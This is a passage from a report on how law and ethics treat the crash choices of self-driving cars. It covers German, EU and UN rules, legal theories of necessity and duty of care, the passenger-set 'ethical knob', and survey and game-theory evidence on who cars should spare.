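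When a car has several occupants, even the meaning of subordination is uncertain. In the truck case, a car that counts all six lives equally would swerve and kill the man on the pavement to save its five passengers. Its manufacturer could say that the car gave his life the same weight as each of theirs. His family could answer that the car had protected its occupants by sacrificing him, which the ordinance was supposed to prevent. The commission's sentence about people who are not involved would support the family, but parliament left it out of section 1e.

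### The European Union's version

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles across the European Union. It covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, run along a fixed route or park themselves. Like the German rules, it gives the highest priority to protecting human life, bans weighting lives by personal characteristics and forbids putting occupants ahead of people outside the vehicle. When a collision threatens, the system must minimise the risks to occupants and other road users, and must brake or steer to avoid the collision if it is reasonably foreseeable.

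The duty to minimise risks does not settle a choice between one person and five, because the regulation does not tell engineers to add everyone's risk together. Adding the risks would favour the five, but minimising the highest individual risk is also a way of minimising risks. For the fallen tree in the previous section, adding the risks sent the car into the tree, while minimising the highest individual risk sent it towards the three pedestrians.

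The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how vulnerable road users are, which section 1e does not. This makes sense for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no bodywork around them, but a pedestrian's frailty is a personal characteristic. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if vulnerability refers to the type of road user. Evans and colleagues suggested that a ranking based on this distinction might comply with German law.

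The regulation also treats a vehicle's risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Hölzer points out that reducing the total number of accidents does not necessarily make the outcome fairer, because the remaining harm might shift from people in cars to pedestrians. The ban on putting the safety of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants gives some protection against this shift, but only if someone checks how the planner distributes risk.

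In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* revised several definitions and added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, but left the crash rules for other driving unchanged. A car that is parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. Such a strict duty is realistic only at very low speeds, where a car can nearly always stop. It prevents hard choices from arising, and the same approach is an option for any street where the authorities are willing to slow traffic enough.

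### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take the form of two instruments because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation, now No. 26, also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

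Neither No. 185 nor the global technical regulation determines the law on the road yet. No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said it was expected to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by an American law firm, explains that each country decides whether and how to bring it into national law, and describes it as almost certain that the United States will not.

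Under the draft global regulation that government experts approved in January, as quoted by Sidley, a system that cannot avoid a collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This clearly covers braking before an impact. It is much less helpful when the car can choose between collisions, because a severe crash with one person and a milder one with three can't be compared until somebody defines a common measure of severity. Sidley's account of the draft mentions no rule about who may be hit.

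Another clause in that draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A lawyer could read this as a reason for the car to stay in its lane. If someone runs into the road and the car hits her while braking, she arguably caused the collision, but if the car swerves into a bystander, the car did. How strongly the clause supports that reading depends on the final wording, which was still under discussion after January. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a 10 February proposal to amend the provisions on causing crashes. The last changes to No. 185, from April to June, mainly concerned numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

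An older UN text, Regulation 157 on lane-keeping systems, leaves the choice unaddressed more openly. It requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", according to the text reproduced by Lexploria, so this requirement does not cover the unavoidable crashes discussed here.

Both new instruments rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. That is a sensible standard for how often a car crashes, but competent human drivers have no settled practice for choosing between victims. A manufacturer might have to explain its rule for that choice in the safety case, which would at least let regulators examine it.

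During the drafting, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question until after the June vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a system must handle, in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists.

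### Which choices the law leaves open

The table applies the German and EU rules to several choices, assuming that the options are otherwise alike.

| The car must hit | Does the law settle the choice? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist or an empty van | Yes, it must hit the van |
| A pedestrian or a dog | Yes, it must hit the dog |
| A girl of 8 or a woman of 80 | No, and the car may not use their ages to decide |
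| A rider with a helmet or one without | Unclear, because a helmet may not be a personal characteristic |
| A wall, killing its passenger, or a pedestrian | Only in part, since it may not favour the passenger |
| One stranger or five | No explicit rule |

The law forbids the car to consider age, so the girl and the woman have equal legal standing and the software must treat them as a tie. Someone who believes the girl has a stronger claim because she has lived so little of her life would think the case has a moral answer, but the law prevents the car from acting on it.

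Parliament did not decide the choice between one stranger and five, so that choice is open for a different reason, but parliament's silence may not amount to permission. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives, and a court could apply that reading to a car even though section 1e does not mention such a ban. A manufacturer therefore takes a legal risk if it programs its cars to save the five, and perhaps also if it lets the five die, because clause (a) requires the system to reduce harm.

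### Whether the state may require fewer deaths

Kirchmair argues that the state must close this gap. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that it requires states to take precautions against known dangers, including those of traffic. Private companies and individuals may not normally decide who lives and who dies, except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. But if the law has no rule for these crashes, carmakers will make that decision. They also have little reason to raise the subject, because no answer to it will help sell cars.

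Kirchmair is more cautious about the content of the rule. Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids programming that minimises deaths, but every policy needs a justification. A state that prescribes such programming shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group, while a ban means that more people die who could have lived. Drawing lots between one person and five would kill three people on average, whereas always sparing the five would kill one. Kirchmair concludes that the duty to protect life may well favour the larger group, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

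Such a rule may not be in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose a car is equally likely to be heading for one person or for a group of five, and normally stays on course. Everyone involved then has a 50% chance of dying. Under a rule that always spares the five, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a one in six chance of dying, or about 17%. But a night worker who usually walks alone might be the single person in nine out of ten such crashes, and her risk would rise from 50% to 90%. The rule would still save many lives overall, but it would not meet the condition in the ethics commission's argument that it reduce everyone's risk equally.

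The same reasoning would have supported the Aviation Security Act. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft will probably die whether or not anyone shoots it down, so a person who could turn out to be either a passenger or a spectator has good reason to favour a shoot-down law. The court still rejected the law. Kirchmair can reply that terrorists impose that choice on the state, while ordinary road users form a community of shared risk, but then the nature of the danger matters too, not only what people would have agreed to beforehand.

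The dignity argument has less support in legal texts outside Germany. Neither the Convention nor Austria's constitution explicitly guarantees human dignity. Kirchmair also cites *Finogenov*, a case about the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, in which Russian forces pumped in gas before storming the building and more than a hundred hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival, but found that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue badly. The precedent is of limited use for cars, as Kirchmair partly concedes, because the operation was meant to save the people it endangered, whereas a pedestrian whom a car hits to spare five others does not benefit from the manoeuvre.

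Kirchmair adds that the number of victims already matters in law, since genocide is punished differently from murder. This is not a good example, because genocide is defined by the intent to destroy a group, not by the number of dead. The laws of war are a better example, because they permit some attacks that will kill civilians as long as the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But they were written for armed conflict, and few people would want to judge a pedestrian's death by that standard.

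Defenders of the German position think the number of people killed is irrelevant. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger argues that programming an algorithm to kill the fewest people violates the right to life and human dignity, though others in Austria disagree. Those who share her view argue that a person killed to save five others has done nothing to lose the protection everyone else has, and that a state requiring this death for the others' benefit is using that person. They add that if the five died instead, the state could regret their deaths but would not have ordered them.

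That last distinction is hard to maintain for a regulated car. If the state requires cars to stay on course, it also prescribes what happens to the people straight ahead. Foot's tram driver was in a similar position, and Foot thought he should steer towards the one person rather than the five. The state could avoid prescribing an outcome by leaving this choice unregulated, as Germany has so far, but then manufacturers decide.

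Even supporters of saving the larger number usually set a limit. In an example from Paulo and Kirchmair's book that Hölzer discusses, an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car into its path, which would kill the passenger inside. Paulo and Kirchmair think a car may swerve away from a larger group towards a smaller one, but nobody may sacrifice this passenger. Their limit preserves part of the dignity argument, since the passenger would be used as a barrier.

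Hölzer objects that philosophers have argued for decades about why redirecting a danger should be more acceptable than using someone to block it, and have found no explanation that convinces most of them. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the contrast famous, eventually gave up the view that a bystander may turn the tram towards one person to save five. Hölzer proposes that cars should brake and not swerve by default. A regulator could write that rule without deciding whether lives can be offset against each other, and an engineer could test it. If five people were straight ahead and one was to the side, the car would still hit the five, though at a lower speed.

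## Proposals to let existing legal duties decide

The new rules that Germany and the European Union wrote for machines leave several choices open. Two proposals turn instead to older law, which courts and legislators developed for people. One, by the criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila, starts from the law of necessity. The other, by a group from Stanford University and the carmaker Ford, starts from American traffic law and the duty of care, which is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. If either proposal is right, the law treats the options alike less often than it seems to. Two people whom an injury model scores alike may have very different legal positions, because one of them caused the danger or is standing where cars should never go.

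### Who has to bear the harm

Excusing a driver after the event gives a programmer no guidance, so Coca-Vila says which manoeuvre is lawful in each of five cases.

| Case | Coca-Vila's answer |
|---|---|
| The brakes fail, and the car can save its passenger only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian | Stay off the pavement |
| About ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can miss them only by killing an elderly cyclist | Hit the young adults |
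| The passenger will die unless the car enters an emergency braking lane, where two children are playing | Enter the lane |
| A pedestrian carelessly steps out, but if the car brakes, a motorcyclist following too closely will crash into it and die | Draw lots |
| The car must either kill a motorcyclist without a helmet or change lanes and slightly injure one with a helmet | Hit the rider with the helmet |

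A car that always put its passenger first would mount the pavement when its brakes failed. Supporters of such cars argue that people won't buy a car that might sacrifice them, so the safety benefits of automation will be lost. Coca-Vila replies that a passenger's understandable wish to survive does not make it lawful to kill someone who has nothing to do with the danger.

A car that minimised total damage would hit the cyclist to save the young adults. Coca-Vila objects that this treats separate people as if they were parts of one person. A person may gladly lose their car to avoid a serious injury, but it does not follow that the state may sacrifice that car to protect a stranger. Small harms to many people also do not add up to a reason to let one person die. A drowning swimmer's claim to rescue is no weaker because the rescue would expose a thousand others to jellyfish stings. For the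 same reason, each young adult's claim is equal to the cyclist's, and the ten claims do not combine into a larger one.

Coca-Vila's alternative starts from the Roman law principle that a misfortune falls on the person it happens to strike. Someone in danger may pass the harm to another person only in certain circumstances.

Under defensive necessity, harm may be directed at a person who is partly responsible for the danger, unless this would do far more damage than it prevents. The young adults caused the emergency by running into the road, so the car must hit them rather than the cyclist, whose life is worth as much as any of theirs.

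Aggressive necessity applies when the person who would be harmed is not involved in the danger. It permits harming that person only to prevent a much greater harm. A hiker who would otherwise freeze to death may pull down somebody's hut for shelter, but a passenger in a car whose brakes have failed may not kill a pedestrian to save himself.

A conflict of duties arises when someone has two equally strong duties and can carry out only one. If a father sees his two children drowning and can reach only one, the law lets him choose. In effect, his duty is to save one or the other. Michael Zimmerman describes Sophie's duty to her children in the same way.

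The careless pedestrian and the motorcyclist come from a puzzle that the German jurist Harro Otto posed in the 1970s. Many criminal lawyers hold that between equal interests, the duty not to harm takes priority over the duty to rescue. On that view, the car would have to run over the pedestrian, because braking would kill the motorcyclist. Coca-Vila finds that absurd, because a mother who starves her child is as guilty as one who strangles it. Coca-Vila argues that the car should draw lots, since the pedestrian and the motorcyclist are both at fault and both part of the same danger. Scharding's lottery tickets give a larger group better odds, but Coca-Vila would not, because a person who happens to be alone has no reason to accept a worse chance.

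Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also relies on legal responsibilities but would let the car brake. Drivers must leave enough room for the vehicle in front to stop suddenly, so the motorcyclist behind is responsible for avoiding a collision. This seems more convincing than a lottery, which would make cars run over pedestrians half the time to protect people who tailgate.

On the prevailing view in continental Europe, as Coca-Vila describes it, a car that cannot stop may not save its passenger by entering an emergency lane with children in it, because the children are uninvolved and their lives are worth at least as much as the passenger's. Coca-Vila disagrees, arguing that deciding whose misfortune the danger is requires first accounting for what people near it can be expected to do lawfully. For example, a signalman who follows the railway's contingency plan may divert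 a train to prevent a head-on collision, even if a lost passenger is standing on the side track. Coca-Vila regards an emergency lane as a similar plan for vehicles that cannot stop, so in law the danger was heading for the children from the start. However, a plan to use an empty lane does not obviously extend to a lane with children in it. In Germany, entering the lane might also breach the 2022 ordinance that forbids prioritizing a car's occupants over people outside it.

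The case of the motorcyclists shows how fault can raise the threshold. The rider without a helmet is in the car's lane and the other rider is uninvolved, so swerving would be a case of aggressive necessity. Because the first rider broke the helmet rule, Coca-Vila requires the harm avoided to be vastly greater than the harm caused, not just substantially greater. The car may swerve to prevent a death if the other rider would suffer only a few bruises, and that rider can claim compensation from the one who was spared. It may not swerve if the other rider would break a bone, so it would stay in its lane and kill the rider without a helmet. The cost function from the start of the report, which scored a broken leg at 20 and a death at 100, would make the car swerve.

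### Keeping third parties out of the crash

The second proposal, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), also draws on the law of necessity, in its American form. It treats driving as a social contract whose terms include court decisions and jury instructions as well as the traffic code. In Florida, for example, a driver can plead necessity if she faced imminent harm, had no reasonable alternative to breaking the law, and avoided more harm than she caused. A Texas court held that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is no offence when it is prudent. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) also starts from Anglo-American case law.

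D'Amato and colleagues turn this into instructions for a planner, using a duty-of-care envelope, the minimum distance the car has to keep from other people and objects. Its size depends on things such as speed and road surface. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through these options in order:

1. Avoid the collision while keeping the proper distance from everyone and obeying the traffic code.
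2. If that is impossible, accept coming too close to the person or object it is about to hit, but to nobody else.
3. If that fails too, break the traffic code, provided this avoids the collision, brings nobody else too close and ends with the car in a safe state.
4. If no path avoids the collision, brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce it, still without endangering anyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes round her. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit her.

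The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, who helped write the proposal, explains the reasoning in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The car still owes a duty of care to a pedestrian who breaches her duty to it, so it must use its full physical abilities to avoid her. But the car must resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. Gerdes calls this "a solution to the AV's trolley problem", and D'Amato and colleagues write that it leaves "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

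That claim is too strong. As Lawlor points out, Judith Jarvis Thomson used the name "trolley problem" for a puzzle about two cases. A bystander may apparently turn a runaway tram towards one person to save five, but a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, and the problem is to explain the difference. The Stanford proposal does not explain it, but it does give programmers an instruction for crashes, which is probably all that most people who ask about self-driving trams and cars want.

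It is also doubtful that existing law contains this instruction. Florida's test compares the harm avoided with the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues instead adopt what they call a strict interpretation, under which every collision counts as harm, regardless of severity, and a car may never cause one collision to prevent another. Taken literally, this would stop a car from scraping an empty parked van to save a pedestrian's life, although section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act would require it to hit the van. Their practical reason is that no car can yet accurately predict the results of a collision. That is a good reason to distrust fine comparisons between injuries, but a planner hardly needs an accurate injury model to choose hitting an empty van over hitting a pedestrian.

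The size of the envelope matters just as much. If the car can miss the pedestrian only by passing 80 centimetres from a cyclist, a half-metre envelope lets it do so, but a one-metre envelope means it has to hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large an envelope would rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. They leave the distance to engineers, who therefore decide how much risk to a bystander is acceptable, even if they call the distance a safety margin.

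### Three situations under both proposals

The table applies both proposals to three cases: a pedestrian who ignores a red light, a brake failure, and two people equally entitled to protection. In each, the car cannot stop in time, and whoever it hits will die.

| Situation | Coca-Vila | D'Amato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out against the light, and the car can miss her only by hitting an uninvolved cyclist | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the pedestrian |
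| The brakes fail, and the car can save its passenger only by hitting a bystander on the pavement | Spare the bystander | Spare the bystander |
| Two people are lawfully in the road, and the car can miss only one of them | Draw lots, unless they are in different lanes | Stay in lane, with no answer if both are in it |

Both proposals settle the first situation, even though the expected deaths are equal for each option. They do so for similar reasons, which rest on the fact that the pedestrian, not the cyclist, created the danger.

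Coca-Vila's account and the Stanford rule also lead to the same result in the brake failure case, as long as a life is at stake on each side. If mounting the pavement would only bruise the bystander, Coca-Vila's account would allow it, since the passenger's life substantially outweighs a bruise. The Stanford rule would not, because injuring the bystander would still breach the duty owed to her.

A brake failure also removes part of the justification for the Stanford proposal. Gerdes lists mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes as ways a collision can happen without any road user breaking a duty to the car. Suppose the brakes fail in front of five people crossing on a green light, and the car could swerve into one bystander on the pavement. None of the six created the conflict, so the car cannot settle it with the person who did. The rule still forbids drawing in the bystander, so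 the car hits the five. Coca-Vila would presumably reach the same result by refusing to add up the five people's claims. Anyone who thinks Foot's tram driver should steer towards the one person will want a further argument for hitting the five, who have done nothing wrong.

The third situation is only partly settled. Coca-Vila thinks that marked lanes create expectations about where a car will go, so a car that changes lanes to hit somebody else is redirecting the danger. If people are walking on an open stretch of road and the car can steer but not brake, nobody has a better claim, in Coca-Vila's view, and the car should choose at random. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, also favours choosing at random between two lives, to respect their equal value. Under the Stanford rule, two people in the car's path are both already part of the danger. The car must do what it can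 to reduce the collision, but the rule doesn't specify which of the two to hit. So Kohler's driver still has no legal reason to steer one way or the other.

### Judging fault in an emergency

Many people think fault should count. Hölzer cites a survey by Bigman and Gray in which 53.1% of respondents preferred to spare people who had obeyed the rules, even when equal treatment was an option. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that the law already distributes many risks according to responsibility, and that this encourages people to behave carefully.

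A car, however, has to judge who is responsible before a crash, and von Ungern-Sternberg notes that this often becomes clear only afterwards. Lawlor imagines a freak wind that blows two pedestrians into the road. To a car's sensors, they would look much like people who had stepped out carelessly or been pushed. In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised similar doubts about whether a car could know what another driver was about to do or how many people were in the next vehicle. Smith suggested simpler rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in lane.

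Lawlor replies by using location instead of fault. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces, and a car may not enter one to reduce casualties if doing so would put someone at more than negligible risk. More generally, people are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they shouldn't be. The car can often check this with its map and sensors, without guessing why anyone is where they are. The Stanford rule has the same advantage, because the planner only has to work out who is in the car's path and who would be in danger if the car left it.

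Lawlor tests the idea on seven adults waiting to cross a road. One runs across and safely reaches the far lane. Five follow too late and are in front of the car, and the seventh stays on the pavement. Lawlor thinks the car should brake without swerving, even though it will hit the five. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five could get the first person killed by following her into the road.

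But someone still has to decide which spaces are safe. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, a legislator could place the risk of being hit by an unstoppable car on everyone within its reach, on all road users including those on pavements, on people in the roadway, or only on people in the car's own lane. If only people in the lane bear the risk, Lawlor's car has to hit the five. If everyone in the roadway bears it, a rule that reduced deaths could send the car towards the woman in the far lane. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the best reason to choose a narrow zone is predictability, since people can then act accordingly. This is a sensible reason for a new rule about where cars may go, but it does not show that an existing rule already decides the case.

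Lawlor's constraint is also strict. In a version of Nyholm and Smids's truck case, staying in lane gives each of five passengers a 36% chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian on the pavement a 1% chance. Staying in lane therefore causes 1.8 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.01, yet Lawlor would not let the car swerve. Lawlor compares this to surgery, where a surgeon may not impose a 1% risk of death on a healthy patient without his consent, even to save five others. Lawlor admits that the cases differ and leaves it to opponents to show why that matters. One difference is that people on and beside roads routinely expose one another to small risks, and most of them benefit from the traffic, whereas the patient only came in for a check-up.

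### A child who runs into the road

Both proposals seem hardest to accept when the person who caused the danger is a small child. Nobody would blame a four-year-old for chasing a ball, but under either proposal the car will hit the child if the only alternative is to kill a cyclist in the next lane.

Coca-Vila can reply that this follows even if the child is blameless. The danger is still hers in law, and passing it to the cyclist would require her life to substantially outweigh his, which no life does. Her innocence matters only when the harms are unequal. A reckless adult may pass on only a very slight injury to save his own life, but a blameless person may pass on a more serious one. The car might therefore be allowed to break the cyclist's leg to save the child, but not to save the reckless adult. To apply this distinction, the car would have to recognise children reliably, and Hölzer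 says current systems cannot reliably detect age. Children are also harder to detect because they are small.

The Stanford proposal best protects children by having the car slow down before an emergency arises. The American model traffic code that D'Amato and colleagues use requires drivers to choose a speed that suits potential hazards as well as actual ones, so a car that passes a playground slowly enough may never have to choose between hitting a child and hitting a cyclist. The proposal does not need the car to distinguish children from adults in the last second before a collision.

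Innocent people can also be travelling with the person at fault. In von Ungern-Sternberg's example, a bus carrying passengers drifts into oncoming traffic because its driver has fallen asleep. In Lawlor's, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car must hit either the motorcycle or a cyclist in a cycle lane. Lawlor argues that the motorcyclist was responsible for protecting the passenger, and that the car's responsibility is not to swerve into the cycle lane. This explains why the cyclist should not have to die for the passenger, even though the passenger is innocent too.

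### Whether the legal answer is the right one

D'Amato and colleagues answer the moral objection with a version of social contract theory in which the only ethical requirement is to follow legal duties. No traffic law could then be morally wrong. They don't seem to believe this about traffic laws in general, since they encourage developers to ask regulators to change rules that hinder mobility without making anyone safer.

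*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* replies more narrowly that if machines have only duties of justice, a legal answer could be enough for a car even if it would not be enough for a person. But the people who choose the car's program still have their other moral duties, and they may think that what the law requires is wrong.

Lawlor defends the particular legal duties, which is a better reply than treating them as facts that end the discussion. We have good reasons to want pavements where people are safe from swerving cars, and to make drivers responsible for leaving enough room to brake. Those reasons can persuade someone who does not think the law is always right. But someone who believes that the number of deaths matters may still conclude that the law should change, because Coca-Vila's car kills up to ten people to spare one.

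Even a good law specifying whom a car must hit would not show that the moral conflict has disappeared. Coca-Vila holds that the grounds for two legal obligations can conflict, but the obligations themselves cannot. On this view, the law imposes whichever obligation has the stronger grounds, or lets the person choose if the grounds are equal. Legal systems have a practical reason to work this way, because punishing people whatever they did would be unfair. But defenders of genuine dilemmas deny that morality has to work the same way.

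## The ethical knob, which lets each passenger choose the rule

An engineer, carmaker or legislator who sets one rule for every car imposes it on passengers who disagree with it. The same passenger may also want different rules on different trips. An 85-year-old woman might want her car to hit a wall rather than a child when she is alone, but not when her grandson is in the back seat.

People's judgements also change with the details of the crash. Habla analysed 12,815 choices by a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes. The average respondent valued passengers and pedestrians equally when the people inside and outside the car were alike and nobody was to blame. Respondents gave passengers more weight if the pedestrians had violated a social norm, and less if the pedestrians were children. A planner with one fixed weight on the passenger's risk cannot adjust for these differences.

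In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) suggest leaving the choice to the passenger. They imagine a dashboard control that sets how much the car should favour the people inside it over the people outside. The passenger chooses the setting before a crash, and the car follows it.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Surveys give some idea of how passengers would set such a knob. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six between June and November 2015 and reported them in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They paid 1,928 Americans 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

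| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to minimise deaths? | Median 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
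| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require such a sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car that the government requires to minimise deaths? | Median 21 out of 100, against 59 without the requirement |

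Most participants admired the self-sacrificing car and were happy for other people to own one, but they would rather ride in a car that protected them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's self-sacrificing cars without choosing one themselves.

The numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Mechanical Turk workers are not necessarily representative of Americans, none of them was buying a car, and every scenario made the deaths certain. Krügel instead showed a representative sample of Germans graphics of ordinary traffic in which the car's position determined how risk was distributed. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict may be milder when nobody faces certain death.

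In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on simple economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned to weigh that payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both approved of cars that save more lives, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members were at risk, while the other did not change its answer. The result reproduces the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found. It is weak evidence about people, because Lu and colleagues trained the model to be self-interested, but it does suggest that self-interest alone can produce the gap.

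### Three settings and a weight

The simplest version of the knob has three positions. On the altruist setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the egoist setting, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. On the impartial setting, everyone counts equally and the car minimises deaths. If the impartial car must choose between one passenger's life and one pedestrian's, it uses a default or chooses at random.

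Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to the other person's, as in the earlier planner that had to choose between a wall and a pedestrian.

In their example, the knob is set to 0.6, which means the passenger values her life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the stranger.

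- Cost of swerving = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Cost of going straight on = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves, despite her preference for herself. If the stranger's risk were 70% instead of 90%, the weighted harm of going straight on would be only 0.28, and the car would go straight on. An impartial car would still swerve, because 0.5 × 0.5 is less than 0.5 × 0.7. A moderately selfish setting therefore changes the outcome only when the two risks are fairly close.

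At an extreme setting such as 0.95, the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as the stranger's, and the car will kill the stranger for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1. If she counts her own life 99 times as much, the car will do so to spare her even a 2% risk, although swerving would have a 98% chance of killing nobody.

The knob also gives passengers less choice than its name implies. Suppose going straight on has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that adds up the risks goes straight on, since 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.8. A car that follows Leben's maximin rule swerves, since nobody then faces a risk above 60%. The passenger is in no danger, so the knob's setting doesn't affect the result, and the designers have to choose between the two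 rules. Contissa and colleagues favour adding up the risks, because someone equally likely to be any of the four people would face a 22.5% risk of death if the car went straight on, compared with 45% if it swerved.

### What the law would let the passenger choose

Contissa and colleagues think the knob has a legal advantage. A human driver who kills someone to save her own life can plead necessity, but it is doubtful whether a programmer in no danger can plead it for a choice made on a passenger's behalf. If the passenger makes the choice herself, the defence might become available again.

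They apply this idea to three crashes in which the car can stay on course or swerve. The table shows whether they think the law would accept staying on course, assuming nobody in the car caused the danger.

| Staying on course | Chosen by a human driver | Chosen by a programmer | Chosen by a passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills several pedestrians but spares one passer-by | Yes | Doubtful | No |
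| Kills one pedestrian but saves the passenger | Yes | Depends on the country | Probably |
| Kills several pedestrians but saves the passenger | Yes | No | Probably |

In the first crash, the human driver can say that she let people die rather than killing someone. Nobody who decides in advance can say this, because programming a car to stay on course is as deliberate as programming it to swerve. The passenger's life is not at stake either, so Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths whatever the knob's setting.

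In the other two crashes, they think necessity could protect even a passenger who chose the egoist setting from criminal punishment, although she might still have to pay compensation. It is odd that deciding in advance takes away one of her excuses but not the other. By their own account, necessity requires a present danger that the person could not otherwise avoid, and someone turning a knob in her driveway faces no danger yet. They answer that her own life will be at stake in the crash and that she had this in mind when she chose. A court might well be less lenient with someone who chose the setting in advance than with a driver who swerved in panic.

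They are also unsure that the defence would cover the extreme settings, because the harm done must be proportionate to the danger. Legislators or judges would have to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. If a knob allowed an unlawful setting, the manufacturer would be liable along with the passenger who used that setting.

In Germany and the European Union, the ban on putting a car's occupants ahead of people outside it appears to exclude every knob position above 0.5. A passenger could still choose between impartiality and altruism, so her main freedom would be to give up her own protection. She probably could not also give up the protection of a friend or a child travelling with her.

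### Why everyone might be safer with one setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting passengers choose their own settings would be bad even for those who wanted the choice, because of the incentives passengers create for one another. A small game illustrates the argument.

Suppose Johanna and Karl will be in a crash, one as the passenger and the other as the pedestrian, and each is equally likely to be either. The car can swerve into a wall, with a 20% chance of killing the passenger, or go straight on, with an 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. Each of them must choose a setting before knowing their role. An impartial car will swerve and an egoist car will go straight on. The table gives each person's overall risk of death.

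| | Karl chooses impartial | Karl chooses egoist |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna chooses impartial | Johanna 10%, Karl 10% | Johanna 50%, Karl 0% |
| Johanna chooses egoist | Johanna 0%, Karl 50% | Johanna 40%, Karl 40% |

If both choose the impartial setting, Johanna is in danger only when she is the passenger, so her risk is half of 20%, or 10%. If Karl switches to the egoist setting, she is also in danger as a pedestrian, which adds half of 80% and raises her risk to 50%.

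Johanna lowers her own risk by ten percentage points if she chooses the egoist setting, whatever Karl does, and Karl has the same incentive. If both act on it, each faces a 40% risk instead of 10%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who began with a moral setting would switch once they realised others were taking advantage of them.

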